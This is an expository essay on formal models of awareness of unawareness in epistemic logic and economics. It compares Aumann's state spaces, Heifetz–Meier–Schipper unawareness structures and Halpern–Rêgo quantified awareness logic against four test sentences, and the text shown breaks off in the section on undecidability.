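# Modelling awareness of unawareness among several agents: events, formulas and objects

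## Unawareness, events, and four sentences to test the models

In game theory and epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge), a person is unaware of something when she has no conception of it. Someone who has never encountered the idea of rain is unaware of it, whereas someone who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow is only uncertain. Economists and computer scientists began to build formal models of unawareness in the late 1980s because the usual models of information represent only uncertainty. In those models, everyone can conceive of every possibility and at worst does not know which one is actual.

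People are often aware that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a general practitioner who sends a patient to an oncologist. He knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help with the treatment, and that he is unaware of them himself. He is unlikely to know which things these are, since if he could name the missing treatment, he would be aware of it. An investor who gives his money to a fund company reasons about the company in much the same way. Such thoughts are ordinary but surprisingly hard to express in a formal model. Existing frameworks differ over whether the unknown thing is an event (a set of states of the world), a formula of a language, or an object, and the question is how much depends on that choice.

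Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, compares unawareness with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can still list them but has trouble assigning them probabilities. Under unawareness, her list omits some contingencies. Everyday English blurs this by using "aware" to mean "knowing", as when we say a driver was "aware of the red light" and mean that she knew it was red. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, separate three senses of the word: attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. The second sense is the one that matters for the doctor.

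A footnote in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), a foundational paper in this literature, distinguishes unawareness from ignorance that a person can recognise. A doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS in the sense that the possibility of such a disease did not occur to her. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, hearing the name would have been enough for her to know that she did not know.

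### States, events and knowledge

The standard model of knowledge in economics goes back to Robert Aumann. It starts from a set Ω of states, each a full description of how things might be. An event is a set of states: the event that it rains is the set of all states in which it rains. "Not" then becomes the complement of a set (written ¬), "and" becomes intersection, and "or" becomes union. A possibility correspondence P gives, for each state s, the set P(s) of states that the agent considers possible there. She knows an event E at s if E is true in every state she considers possible, so that P(s) lies inside E. The knowledge operator K collects the states where this happens:

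K(E) = the set of all states s such that P(s) ⊆ E.

K(E) is also a set of states, so it is an event and K applies to it. K(K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that she knows E. When there are several agents, each has her own operator, and K₁(K₂(E)) is the event that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows E.

An agent in a windowless room considers two states possible whatever the weather, r (it rains) and d (it is dry), so P(r) = P(d) = {r, d}. She never knows that it rains, so K({r}) is empty. Her not knowing is therefore true in both states, and since she knows whatever is true in both states, she knows that she does not know. She is simply uncertain about the rain. In Aumann's own model, agents always know when they do not know something, a property called negative introspection, because the sets P(s) partition Ω.

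Changing one entry gives P(r) = {r} and P(d) = {r, d}. This agent hears the rain on the roof when it falls, but concludes nothing from silence. On a dry day she does not know that it rains. The event that she does not know it is {d}, and she never knows {d}, so she also does not know that she does not know. This looked like unawareness to several economists. In an example from Dekel and colleagues about building a house, the owner failed to foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he planned. He did not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that he knew he did not know about them.

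The weather example is imperfect because on a dry day the agent knows that she does not know that she does not know that it rains. Dekel and colleagues use a three-state story, adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos, in which the ignorance continues at every level. In state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks. In state b there is a dog intruder and the cat howls. In state c there is nobody and the night is silent. Sherlock Holmes would infer c from the silence, but Watson infers nothing, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c Watson does not know {a}, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end.

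The model behaves as one would hope until we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. The event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. He does not know {c} in any state, so "Watson does not know {c}" is true in every state, and he knows whatever is true in every state. He therefore knows that he does not know {c}, which makes him aware of {c} by the same test that made him unaware of {a}. So at c, Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of the intruder.

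### Why one state space leaves no room

The Watson story fails for a general reason. Dekel and colleagues do not specify how unawareness arises. They consider any operator U that meets three conditions, where U(E) is the event that the agent is unaware of E.

- Plausibility: whoever is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
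- KU introspection: an agent never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it. In symbols, K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware that she is unaware of it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The argument for KU introspection is by contradiction. If the agent knows that she is unaware of E, then she is unaware of E, because whatever she knows is true. But she must have E in mind to know this, so she is also aware of E.

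A fourth property, necessitation, concerns knowledge alone: K(Ω) = Ω, meaning that the agent always knows what is true in every state. Any possibility correspondence delivers it automatically, since P(s) is always a part of Ω. The four properties together leave nothing to be unaware of:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second uses plausibility with the event U(E) in place of E. The third uses KU introspection. The agent never knows that she is unaware of E, so the event that she does not know this is Ω. By necessitation she knows Ω in every state, so the event that she does not know Ω is empty. Hence U(E) is empty for every event E.

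Giving up necessitation alone does not help much, because Dekel and colleagues also prove that if K is monotone (whoever knows E knows everything that E implies), then an agent who is unaware of one event knows no event at all. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, nonetheless blames necessitation and redefines knowledge so that an agent does not know Ω in states where she is unaware of something. This removes the contradiction, but under the new operator Watson knows nothing at c, not even that one of the three possibilities obtains, as the monotonicity result implies.

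Fritz and Lederman have a better objection. The third step of the proof needs KU introspection to hold in every state of the model, but a model contains two kinds of states. Some represent situations the analyst wants to describe ("real" states), and others only specify what an agent considers possible. The arguments for the three conditions do not show that they must hold in states of the second kind. Fritz and Lederman build a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout, the three conditions hold at one distinguished state, and the agent is unaware of an event at that state. They add that we should expect violations at other states. By AU introspection and plausibility, an unaware agent does not know that she does not know that she is unaware, so she must consider possible some state in which she does know that she is unaware.

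This is correct, and it makes the 1998 theorem weaker than its reputation. But Fritz and Lederman also give a second impossibility result, whose conditions need to hold only at a single state. Suppose that whoever is aware of "not p" is aware of p, and whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. An agent who is aware of some event E is then aware of Ω, because E and "E and Ω" are the same set of states. She is therefore also aware of the negation of Ω, the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption about "and" for some senses of awareness. That is hard to accept when awareness means conception, since nobody can conceive of rain with wind without conceiving of wind. A single state space therefore still seems to be the wrong tool for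 modelling the kind of unawareness that sends a patient to a specialist.

Dekel and colleagues trace the difficulty to a combination of two assumptions. The first is that all states are real, meaning that every proposition is either true or false in each of them. The second is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states where it is true. They lean towards giving up the first, because the states of a standard model are both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's, and an unaware agent's descriptions ought to leave out what she is unaware of.

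### Knowing that there is something, and knowing what it is

Dekel and colleagues saw no conflict between KU introspection and the doctor's thought. Under KU introspection, an agent never knows that she is unaware of E, whatever E may be, which seems to rule out her knowing that she is unaware of anything. They wrote that an agent may well know that she is unaware of some event, but cannot know which event it is.

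The difference lies in the order of "know" and "there is". Compare two claims:

- There is an x such that I know I am unaware of x.
- I know that there is an x I am unaware of.

The holder of a lottery ticket knows that some ticket will win, but there is no particular ticket that she knows will win. Philosophers call knowledge about a particular thing *de re* and knowledge that there is some such thing *de dicto*. KU introspection rules out only *de re* knowledge of one's own unawareness.

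The algebra of events confirms this. "There is an event she is unaware of" is the union of U(E) over all events E. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty for each E, so the union of the sets K(U(E)) is empty too. But K of a union can be larger than the union of the Ks. In the windowless room, the agent never knows {r} and never knows {d}, yet she always knows {r, d}. Similarly, she might know that some U(E) obtains without knowing, for any particular E, that U(E) obtains.

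If the doctor is unaware of one particular drug in every state he considers possible, however, then by the definition of K he knows that he is unaware of that drug, and KU introspection fails. A model can avoid this by letting the unknown thing differ from one possible state to another, as in the lottery, or by requiring that nobody knows a statement that mentions something she has no conception of. Halpern and Rêgo illustrate the second approach with an investor and a broker in a model with only one state, where nothing can vary. The broker is aware of a coming announcement by Amazon and the investor is not. The investor knows that the broker is aware of something he himself is not aware of, but he does not know that the announcement is such a thing, because he is not aware of statements about it.

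In a model with a single state space and no such filter, the lottery route fails once the three conditions on unawareness are combined with two usual properties of knowledge, monotonicity and truth (whatever an agent knows is the case). By the monotonicity result, an agent knows nothing in any state where she is unaware of something, so she does not know that there is something she is unaware of. In every other state there is nothing she is unaware of, so by truth she cannot know that there is.

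Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches a related limit without an unawareness operator. He reads ¬K(Ω) as the event that the agent's knowledge has a gap, and proves that K(¬K(Ω)) is always empty. This set lies inside ¬K(Ω) by truth and inside K(Ω) by monotonicity, and those two events have no state in common. Even after discovering a new event, an agent can know that her knowledge had a gap before, but never that it has one now. Rathke concludes that she cannot know whether or not she knows everything. The proof covers the part of this that matters for the doctor, which is that she never knows there is a gap. Since doctors do know that their knowledge has gaps, the model needs more structure.

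### Events, formulas and objects

The frameworks that add this structure fall into two groups. In an event-based model, knowledge and awareness apply only to events, and the model contains no formal language or further entities. Aumann's model is event-based, as is the one in *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004), which replaces the single state space with many spaces ordered by how much they can describe. In a non-event-based model, awareness applies to something else. Halpern and Rêgo apply it to formulas, giving each agent, at each state, a list of the formulas she is aware of. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung apply it to objects, such as a product design or a legal right.

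A model can also fail to address the doctor's thought because it cannot express it, as Board and Chung point out in the *Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design*, Volume 7, Issue 1 (2022). Applied economists had been writing models in which a buyer and a seller are unaware of a better design and know that they may be. Many of the foundational models, however, used a language without words such as "everything", so in those models it is neither true nor false that an agent is aware that she is not aware of everything. Whatever its basic entities, a model therefore needs some counterpart of "there is" and "every", and it must specify what these words range over.

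### The four test sentences

Four sentences, given in order of increasing difficulty, distinguish the frameworks well. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) works through versions of all four as events. In the symbols below, agent 1 is the speaker, Aᵢ(x) means "agent i is aware of x", Uᵢ(x) means "agent i is unaware of x", ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀x means "for every x".

1. I know there is something I am unaware of: K₁(∃x U₁(x)).
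2. I do not know whether there is anything I am unaware of: ¬K₁(∃x U₁(x)) and ¬K₁(∀x A₁(x)).
3. I know you are aware of something I am unaware of: K₁(∃x (U₁(x) and A₂(x))).
4. I know that agents 2 and 3 are each aware of something I am unaware of, but that nothing I am unaware of is something both of them are aware of: K₁(∃x (U₁(x) and A₂(x)) and ∃x (U₁(x) and A₃(x)) and not ∃x (U₁(x) and A₂(x) and A₃(x))).

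Sentence 1 is the bare *de dicto* thought, and any model of awareness of unawareness has to allow it alongside KU introspection.

Sentence 2 sounds more modest but is harder to model. The speaker must consider two states possible, one in which there is something she is unaware of and one in which there is nothing. Most models also assume that people know what they are aware of, which makes her awareness the same in both states, so the states must differ in what there is to be aware of. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, rebuilt their logic because its first version used one fixed language for all states and could not make this sentence true. Sentence 2 is also the one most needed in applied work. One case Board and Chung cite is an American founding father who drafts a Bill of Rights that a judge will read 200 years later, and who is not sure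 whether he has failed to think of some rights.

Sentence 3 is the doctor's reason for the referral. It involves a second person, so the model must let one agent reason about another's awareness when it extends beyond her own. The model must also let her refer to what she is missing without being able to say what it is. An agent could satisfy sentence 1 and have no idea whether anyone else is aware of more than she is.

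Sentence 4 also matters in practice. Suppose that the general practitioner can consult an oncologist and a geneticist. If one of them were aware of everything the other is aware of, a single referral would cover all the new ideas. If each is aware of things that are new to the practitioner, and they share none of these things, he needs two referrals. To express this, he has to compare what the two specialists are aware of, even though he has no concepts of his own for the things that are new to him. A model that can only rank people as more or less aware cannot express the comparison, because neither specialist ranks above the other.

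Aumann's model is the baseline for the comparison. With one state space and the properties listed above, U₁(E) is empty for every event E. The event that there is something agent 1 is unaware of is therefore empty too, so sentences 1, 3 and 4 are false in every state. Sentence 2 is also false in every state, because agent 1 always knows that she is aware of everything.

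## The event-based starting point of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper

Dekel and colleagues leaned towards letting an unaware agent's states omit whatever she has no conception of. Heifetz and colleagues used this idea to build a model called the unawareness structure, and published it in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2006.

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had already given a single agent a smaller "subjective" space, whose states lack the vocabulary for the things she is unaware of. One such space is not enough for several agents, because Ann may be unaware of one thing and wonder whether Bob is unaware of another. The states she considers possible then belong to one space, and the states she thinks Bob may consider possible belong to a still poorer one. An unawareness structure therefore contains a family of spaces.

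### Spaces, projections and events

Each space has a vocabulary, which is the set of matters its states describe. One space ranks above another if its states describe everything the other's states do, and possibly more. Two spaces need not be comparable, since one may describe the weather but not the stock market, while the other describes the stock market but not the weather. The spaces form a complete lattice, so any collection of them has a least expressive space that covers all their vocabularies. In particular, there is a most expressive space, T, and a least expressive one.

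A projection leads from each richer space to each poorer one. It deletes from a state the facts that the poorer space cannot express, so "rain and wind" projects to "rain". Every state in the poorer space is the projection of at least one richer state, and projecting in two steps gives the same result as projecting in one.

An event is built from a set D of states within a single space S. The event, written D↑, contains D and every state in a richer space that projects into D. D is its base and S its base-space. For example, the event that it rains has its base in the space that describes only rain, but it also contains the states "rain and wind" and "rain and no wind" from the richer space that describes both.

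Negation is relative to the base-space. If D↑ is an event with base-space S, its negation ¬(D↑) is (S∖D)↑, which contains the states in which the event can be expressed and is false. Heifetz and colleagues work through a case with three facts p, q and r, and one space for each subset of the facts, which gives eight spaces and 27 states. Fact r is true in nine states and false in another nine, and the remaining nine belong to spaces without r. If negation were the ordinary complement, those last nine would also count as states where r is false, and an agent who considered only such states possible would know that r is false without ever having heard of r.

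This definition has two other consequences that matter later. First, each space S has its own empty event ∅ₛ, which is the negation of S↑ and represents a contradiction in the vocabulary of S. Second, "E or F", which the model defines as "not (not E and not F)", has a truth value only in states where both E and F can be expressed. In a state that describes only rain, "it rains or the drug works" has no truth value, even if it rains.

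The formal definition contains only sets and functions, so talk of vocabularies is an interpretation. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005) justify this interpretation in *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* by constructing such a structure from a formal language. They take one space for each subset of the basic propositions. Each state in a space is a set of formulas built from those propositions, containing as many as it can without contradiction. Only the states of T fully describe reality. States in lower spaces describe a situation as it appears to someone who is unaware of part of it.

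### What an agent considers possible

Each agent has a possibility correspondence P, as in Aumann's model, but the states in P(s) may lie in a poorer space than s does. P meets five conditions.

- Confinement: all the states she considers possible at s lie in one space, which is no more expressive than the space of s.
- Generalized reflexivity: she never rules out the truth. Either s itself or its projection to the space of P(s) is among the states she considers possible.
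- Stationarity: in every state she considers possible, she considers the same states possible.
- Projections preserve ignorance: in a poorer version of a state, she does not know or become aware of anything new.
- Projections preserve knowledge: in a poorer version of a state, she keeps all the knowledge that the poorer space can express.

The knowledge operator K is defined as in Aumann, except that K(E) can include states from every space. If there is no state in which the agent knows E, K(E) is the empty event of E's base-space. K(E) is always an event with the same base-space as E. Generalized reflexivity implies that an agent knows only events that are true. It places s or its projection in P(s), so if P(s) lies inside E, then s or its projection lies in E. Since an event contains all richer versions of its states, s lies in E too.

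Write S(E) for the base-space of E. The event S(E)↑ contains every state that can express E, so it is the tautology "E or not E". An agent is aware of E if she knows this tautology:

A(E) = K(S(E)↑), and U(E) = ¬A(E).

An agent is aware of E when every state she considers possible can express E. The 2004 draft instead defined unawareness of E as not knowing E and not knowing that one does not know it, U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). The two definitions agree. By stationarity, an agent knows E in either all or none of the states she considers possible. So if all of them can express E, she either knows E or knows that she does not know it.

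On this definition, awareness of an event depends only on its base-space, so an agent who is aware of E is also aware of ¬E and of every other event with the same base-space. KU introspection also follows, since an agent who knew U(E) would consider only states in which E can be expressed, and would therefore be aware of E. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, reports that KU introspection can fail in structures without generalized reflexivity and stationarity. A strong notion of knowledge therefore supports KU introspection here, whereas the two conflict in a single state space.

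### One drug and a practitioner who has never heard of it

The smallest interesting structure has two spaces. The upper space has two states, q and ¬q, where q stands for "the new drug would help this patient". The lower space has a single state b, for blank, and both upper states project to it. Ω now denotes the set of all three states. There are six events: {q}, {¬q}, {q, ¬q}, Ω, and one empty event for each space. The set {b} is not an event, because an event that contains a state must also contain every state that projects to it.

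The general practitioner is agent 1, and he considers only b possible, whatever the state: P₁(q) = P₁(¬q) = P₁(b) = {b}. Write [q] for the event {q} and ∅ᵤ for the empty event of the upper space. Then:

- A₁([q]) = K₁({q, ¬q}) = ∅ᵤ, since {b} does not lie inside {q, ¬q}.
- U₁([q]) = ¬∅ᵤ = {q, ¬q}.
- K₁(U₁([q])) = K₁({q, ¬q}) = ∅ᵤ.
- U₁(U₁([q])) = {q, ¬q}.

In both upper states he is unaware of the drug, does not know that he is unaware of it, and is unaware of being unaware. State b belongs neither to U₁([q]) nor to its negation, so whether he is unaware of the drug is undefined there.

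Plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection therefore all hold, and so does necessitation, since K₁(Ω) = Ω. The first two steps of the 1998 proof are still valid, but the third fails because it equates the event that the agent does not know U(E) with Ω. Here that event is {q, ¬q}, which is a tautology only in the upper vocabulary. The practitioner knows Ω but does not know {q, ¬q}, so the proof yields {q, ¬q} instead of the empty event.

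The second impossibility result, by Fritz and Lederman, relied on there being only one empty event. Here, the practitioner is aware of Ω and of its negation, the contradiction of the lower space, but conjoining that contradiction with [q] gives a different empty event, ∅ᵤ, of which he is unaware. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper can therefore keep the plausible assumption that anyone who conceives of "p and q" conceives of both p and q.

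The practitioner knows nothing substantive in a structure this small. The 2004 draft gives a larger example with one agent, two facts p and q, and 49 states. In some of these states, the agent knows p and is unaware of q, which the monotonicity result rules out in a single state space.

This requires the restriction on which sets count as events. If we pooled q, ¬q and b into one Aumann space, {b} would be an event, and the practitioner would "know" it at q, where it is false. Heifetz and colleagues point out that pooling the spaces violates the truth property and brings back the 1998 critique.

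### What he can think about the oncologist

We can add an oncologist, agent 2, who knows whether the drug would help: P₂(q) = {q}, P₂(¬q) = {¬q} and P₂(b) = {b}. She is aware of [q] in both upper states. She also knows in both states that the practitioner is unaware of it, because K₂(U₁([q])) = K₂({q, ¬q}) = {q, ¬q}.

He is also unaware of A₂([q]), the event that agent 2 is aware of [q]. This event has the same base-space as [q], so K₁(A₂([q])) is empty. Schipper lists as a general property of the model that an agent is aware of E exactly when she is aware of the event that another agent is aware of E. This is the right result for the particular drug, since nobody can wonder whether a colleague has heard of a drug without having that drug in mind.

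Confinement also limits how much awareness the practitioner can attribute to the oncologist. The states he considers possible all lie in one space, and in each of them the oncologist's possible states lie in that space or a poorer one. So in every situation he can imagine, she is aware of at most what he is aware of. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, note that one can read the part of the lattice at and below an agent's space as that agent's own model. The practitioner's model consists of b alone, where the two doctors are exactly alike, so although he believes nothing false, he has no reason to refer anybody to her.

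Unawareness structures work well for an agent reasoning about others who are aware of less than she is. She can be uncertain whether a colleague has heard of something she has in mind, whatever she knows about the thing itself. In Jing Li's parallel model, by contrast, an agent who was certain of the answers to all the questions she was aware of also had to know which questions everyone else was aware of. Heifetz and colleagues avoid this by including states that look superfluous when there is only one agent. Their 49-state example has states in the space for p in which the agent is unaware of p. She never considers these states possible, but a second agent who is uncertain about her awareness must be able to.

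### Why nobody can know that something is missing

The practitioner's general thought does not mention the drug, so nothing said so far rules out that thought. In a single space, a union of events expressed it. The obvious counterpart here is the disjunction of U₁(F) over all events F, which we call W₁.

A disjunction is defined only in states that can express all its parts. W₁ has a part for every event, so its base-space is T, the most expressive space. In the two-space example, W₁ is {q, ¬q}. It is correctly true in both upper states, but the practitioner never knows it.

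K₁(W₁) is likewise empty in every unawareness structure. To know W₁, agent 1 would have to consider only states of T possible. Every event is expressible in those states, so she would be aware of everything. But what an agent knows is true, so W₁ would hold and she would be unaware of something.

Being aware of every event is the same as knowing the tautology of T, so W₁ = ¬K₁(T) = U₁(T). The *de dicto* thought "there is something I am unaware of" therefore becomes *de re* unawareness of one particular event. KU introspection, which was supposed to restrict only knowledge about particular things, now applies to it. Rathke proves that K(¬K(Ω)) is empty by the same argument, with the whole of a single space in place of T.

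The agent is also unaware of W₁ wherever it is true, since awareness of W₁ requires knowing the tautology of T. So the practitioner cannot ask himself whether there is something he has never thought of. Only an agent who is aware of everything can ask this, and she knows that there is no such thing in her case.

One possible repair is to use the plain set-theoretic union, which also contains states from poorer spaces, even though this union is generally not an event. The states an agent considers possible cannot all lie in a space S if in each of them she is unaware of something S can express. By stationarity, she would consider the same states possible in each of them, and since those states lie in S, she would be aware of everything S can express.

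The other repair uses implicit knowledge, which is roughly what an agent would know if she were aware of the matter. Schipper caricatures it with an Isaac Newton who regrets that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. Unawareness structures do not contain this notion, and *Awareness Logic* (2021) points out that they do not settle an agent's "true" uncertainty, even at a state of T. Schipper proposes to derive this uncertainty by counting as possible every state of T that projects into the agent's possibility set. For the practitioner at q these states are q and ¬q, so he implicitly knows W₁. But W₁ is the same event as U₁([q]), so he implicitly knows that he is unaware of the drug. This cannot be the thought behind the referral, because that thought is conscious and he has it without the drug in mind.

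Halpern and Rêgo had noticed the gap. Without its quantifiers, their own logic obeys the same axioms as the structures of Heifetz and colleagues, but the full logic can also express knowledge of unawareness. For the lattice of spaces, they wrote that it was "not clear how to capture knowledge of unawareness directly". Schipper put this sentence at the head of his 2022 paper and treated the question as open. He adds something to the states of the poorer spaces so that those states can differ in what there is to be aware of.

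### The four sentences

Sentence 1, "I know there is something I am unaware of", is the event K₁(W₁). It is false in every state of T, and states of poorer spaces cannot express it.

Sentence 2, "I do not know whether there is anything I am unaware of", is true at q, but for the wrong reason. The practitioner does not know W₁, and he does not know its negation, because the negation is false. The formula is true for the same reason in every state of T where an agent is unaware of something, but it then describes only someone to whom the question has never occurred. A person who says sentence 2 has the question in mind, so we should also require that he is aware of W₁. With that addition the sentence is false everywhere, because anyone aware of W₁ is aware of everything and knows that he is.

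Sentence 3, the reason for the referral, fails because it requires the practitioner to know that there is something he is unaware of and the oncologist is aware of. In both upper states of the example there is such a thing, and the oncologist knows this. The practitioner does not know it, and no one in his position could, since knowing it would imply knowing W₁.

Sentence 4 fails for the same reason, but the structure represents its content well. Take two drugs, p and q, and four spaces that describe both, only p, only q, or neither. Let the oncologist's possible states lie in the space for p, the geneticist's in the space for q, and the practitioner's in the space that describes neither. In the states of T, each specialist is then aware of a drug that the practitioner is unaware of, and the two specialists are aware of different drugs. A colleague who is aware of both drugs can know all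 this and conclude that two referrals are necessary, but the practitioner, who has to make them, cannot.

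## Halpern and Rêgo's quantification over formulas

In an unawareness structure, the practitioner cannot think "there is something I am unaware of", because the event that expresses this thought includes the vocabulary of every other event in the model. Halpern and Rêgo avoid this problem by using a formal language that contains "there is". The formula "there is an x that I am unaware of" mentions no drug, so somebody who has never heard of the drug can still be aware of the formula.

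Halpern and Rêgo presented a first logic of this kind in 2006 (journal version 2009) and a revised one, which can make test sentence 2 true, in 2009 (journal version 2013). Both extend an older logic that has no "there is".

### Awareness as a list of formulas

The older logic is the Logic of General Awareness, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published in 1988. It addresses what the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had called logical omniscience. In a standard model of knowledge, an agent knows every tautology and everything that follows from what she knows. This is unrealistic for people who have limited time to reason or lack some of the concepts involved.

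The language starts from primitive propositions, which are simple statements such as "it rains". Longer formulas combine these with "not" and "and", and with operators for what each agent knows and is aware of. A model, or awareness structure, has a set of states and a possibility correspondence for each agent, as Aumann's model does, and it specifies which primitive propositions are true in each state. It also contains, for each agent and each state, a list of the formulas that the agent is aware of there. Three operators describe agent i:

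- Kᵢφ means that i implicitly knows φ. It is true in a state if φ is true in every state that i considers possible there.
- Aᵢφ means that i is aware of φ. It is true in a state if φ is on i's list there.
- Xᵢφ means that i explicitly knows φ. It is true if i implicitly knows φ and is also aware of φ.

Implicit knowledge is Aumann's knowledge applied to formulas. The doctor actually has the thought, so it has to be explicit knowledge, and the K₁ in the four test sentences becomes X₁ here.

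Fagin and Halpern allow any list, so "aware of φ" can mean that the agent is familiar with everything φ mentions, or that she can work out whether φ is true within a given time. Schipper suggests that lists could describe people who read only the first few results of an online search, since "φ and ψ" can be on a list when "ψ and φ" is not.

This freedom separates formulas from events. "It rains or it does not" and "the drug helps or it does not" are both true in every state, so they are the same event, yet a person can be aware of one formula and unaware of the other. Awareness therefore no longer depends only on the set of states in which something is true. Dekel and colleagues had assumed that it does, and this was one of the two assumptions they blamed for their impossibility result. Their proof also needs necessitation, but explicit knowledge satisfies only a weaker form of it, in which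 an agent knows a formula that is true in all states if she is aware of it.

When awareness means conception, economists usually impose two conditions on the lists:

- An agent is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every primitive proposition in it.
- An agent knows what she is aware of, so her list is the same in every state she considers possible.

KU introspection then follows by the argument in the first section, because anyone aware of the formula "I am unaware of q" is also aware of q.

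The 1988 language, however, cannot express statements about propositions in general. One can write "I am unaware of q" for each particular q, but the practitioner cannot know any of these formulas.

### What "every x" ranges over

Halpern and Rêgo add variables (x, y, and so on) and the expression "for every x". As usual, "there is an x such that φ" abbreviates "not every x is such that not φ". The formula for sentence 1 is X₁(∃x ¬A₁x).

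Logicians had long combined "for every" with knowledge operators by letting x stand for a truth value in each state, which amounts to an event. This does not work with lists, because they contain formulas, not events. Under the usual reading, the truth of A₁x depends on whether the letter x is on the agent's list, not on what x stands for, so "she is aware of every x" and "she is aware of some x" would always have the same truth value.

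Halpern and Rêgo instead treat x as a placeholder for formulas. "Every x is φ" is true in a state if φ is true there for every formula put in place of x. But if x could be any formula, this rule would be circular. For example, "for every x, x" means that every formula is true. To find out whether it is true, we would have to check every formula, including "for every x, x" itself, so we would already need to know the answer.

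They therefore let x range only over quantifier-free sentences, which are formulas without variables and without "for every" or "there is". Each replacement now removes a quantifier and adds none, so the evaluation always ends. The troublesome formula is false, because x can stand for "p and not p".

The restriction matters little when awareness depends only on primitive propositions. An agent aware of all quantifier-free formulas is then aware of all primitive propositions, and hence of every formula in the language. Oddly, though, an agent can be aware of no quantifier-free formula and still be aware of the formula expressing this.

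### The investor and the broker

The model behind the first section's example of the investor and the broker is small enough to check by hand. It has a single state, in which two propositions are true: p, that the NASDAQ stock index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow, and q, that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow. The investor is agent 1 and the broker is agent 2. Their lists are:

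- Investor: p, and ∃x(A₂x and ¬A₁x).
- Broker: p, q, A₂q, ¬A₁q, and the conjunction "A₂q and ¬A₁q".

The second formula on the investor's list means that the broker is aware of something the investor is not. It is true because q is on the broker's list and not on the investor's. The investor considers only the one state possible, so he implicitly knows the formula, and since it is also on his list, he explicitly knows it.

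He does not know this of any particular formula. To know it of some ψ, he would have to be aware of "A₂ψ and ¬A₁ψ", and neither of the two formulas on his list has this form. He *implicitly* knows it of q, since with a single state he implicitly knows everything that is true. The whole difference between knowing that there is such a formula and knowing which formula it is therefore comes from the list.

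Halpern and Rêgo also describe how the difference can arise without the list. When the investor considers several states possible, he can implicitly know that the broker is aware of something new to him, even though no single formula fits that description in all of them. The lottery in the first section works this way.

In the example, the broker knows that he is aware of q and that the investor is not, but oddly he does not explicitly know that there is a formula of which he is aware and the investor is not, because that general statement is missing from his list. The lists are also too short to meet the first of the two conditions, since the investor is aware of p but not of "not p". Both problems disappear if the investor is aware of all formulas that contain no primitive proposition other than p, and the broker is aware of all formulas built from p and q. Both lists then include ∃x(A₂x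 and ¬A₁x), because this formula contains no primitive propositions. By KU introspection, the investor still does not know of any particular formula that the broker is aware of it and he himself is not.

The same reasoning makes everybody aware of the formula "there is something I am unaware of". In 2006 Halpern and Rêgo considered this unreasonable for many applications and proposed a weaker condition to avoid it. But under the weaker condition, anyone who is aware of at least one primitive proposition p is still aware of the formula, because she is aware of "I am unaware of p" and can generalise from it. The two conditions are equivalent for such a person, and Halpern and Rêgo later adopted the stronger one.

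In Halpern and Rêgo's logic, every agent can ask whether there is something she is unaware of, so the logic cannot represent someone to whom the question has never occurred. Unawareness structures have the opposite problem, because in them only an agent who is aware of everything can ask it. Halpern and Rêgo's error seems the smaller one when modelling doctors, since any doctor who has ever referred a patient has asked the question.

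### The axioms and the Barcan property

Halpern and Rêgo prove that a short set of axioms yields exactly the formulas that are true in every state of every model. The axioms for implicit knowledge are the usual ones. An agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Optionally, we can add that what she knows is true, that she knows what she knows, and that she knows what she does not know. One more axiom defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness.

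The axioms for "every" are also familiar. If φ holds for every x, then it holds when any quantifier-free formula replaces x. If φ implies ψ for every x, and φ holds for every x, then ψ holds for every x. Putting "for every x" in front of a formula that does not mention x makes no difference.

The last axiom is named after the logician Ruth Barcan. If for every x the agent knows that x is so and so, then she knows that every x is so and so. It holds here because x ranges over the same quantifier-free formulas in all states. If the agent implicitly knows of each of these formulas that it is so and so, then each of them is so and so in every state she considers possible. She therefore implicitly knows that every x is so and so.

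The proof that the axioms suffice requires infinitely many primitive propositions. With only one, p, a single agent who always knows what she knows and what she does not know could know only finitely many things, up to equivalence. "For every x" could then amount to a finite list of formulas joined by "and", and a finite language would need further axioms to capture such equivalences.

If the language has operators only for awareness and explicit knowledge, the two conditions on lists make another axiom necessary: an agent who is unaware of something explicitly knows that there is something she is unaware of. Sentence 1 is therefore true whenever it can be. In an unawareness structure, by contrast, no agent can know that she is unaware of something.

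### No procedure for deciding what is valid

A formula is valid if it is true in every state of every model. Because the axioms are complete, a computer could list all valid formulas by generating all proofs. But Halpern and Rêgo show that no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid. The 2009 journal version also reports that validity is recursively enumerable but not decidable.

The 2006 version also establishes which features of the logic are responsible. Any one of the following is enough to make validity undecidable:

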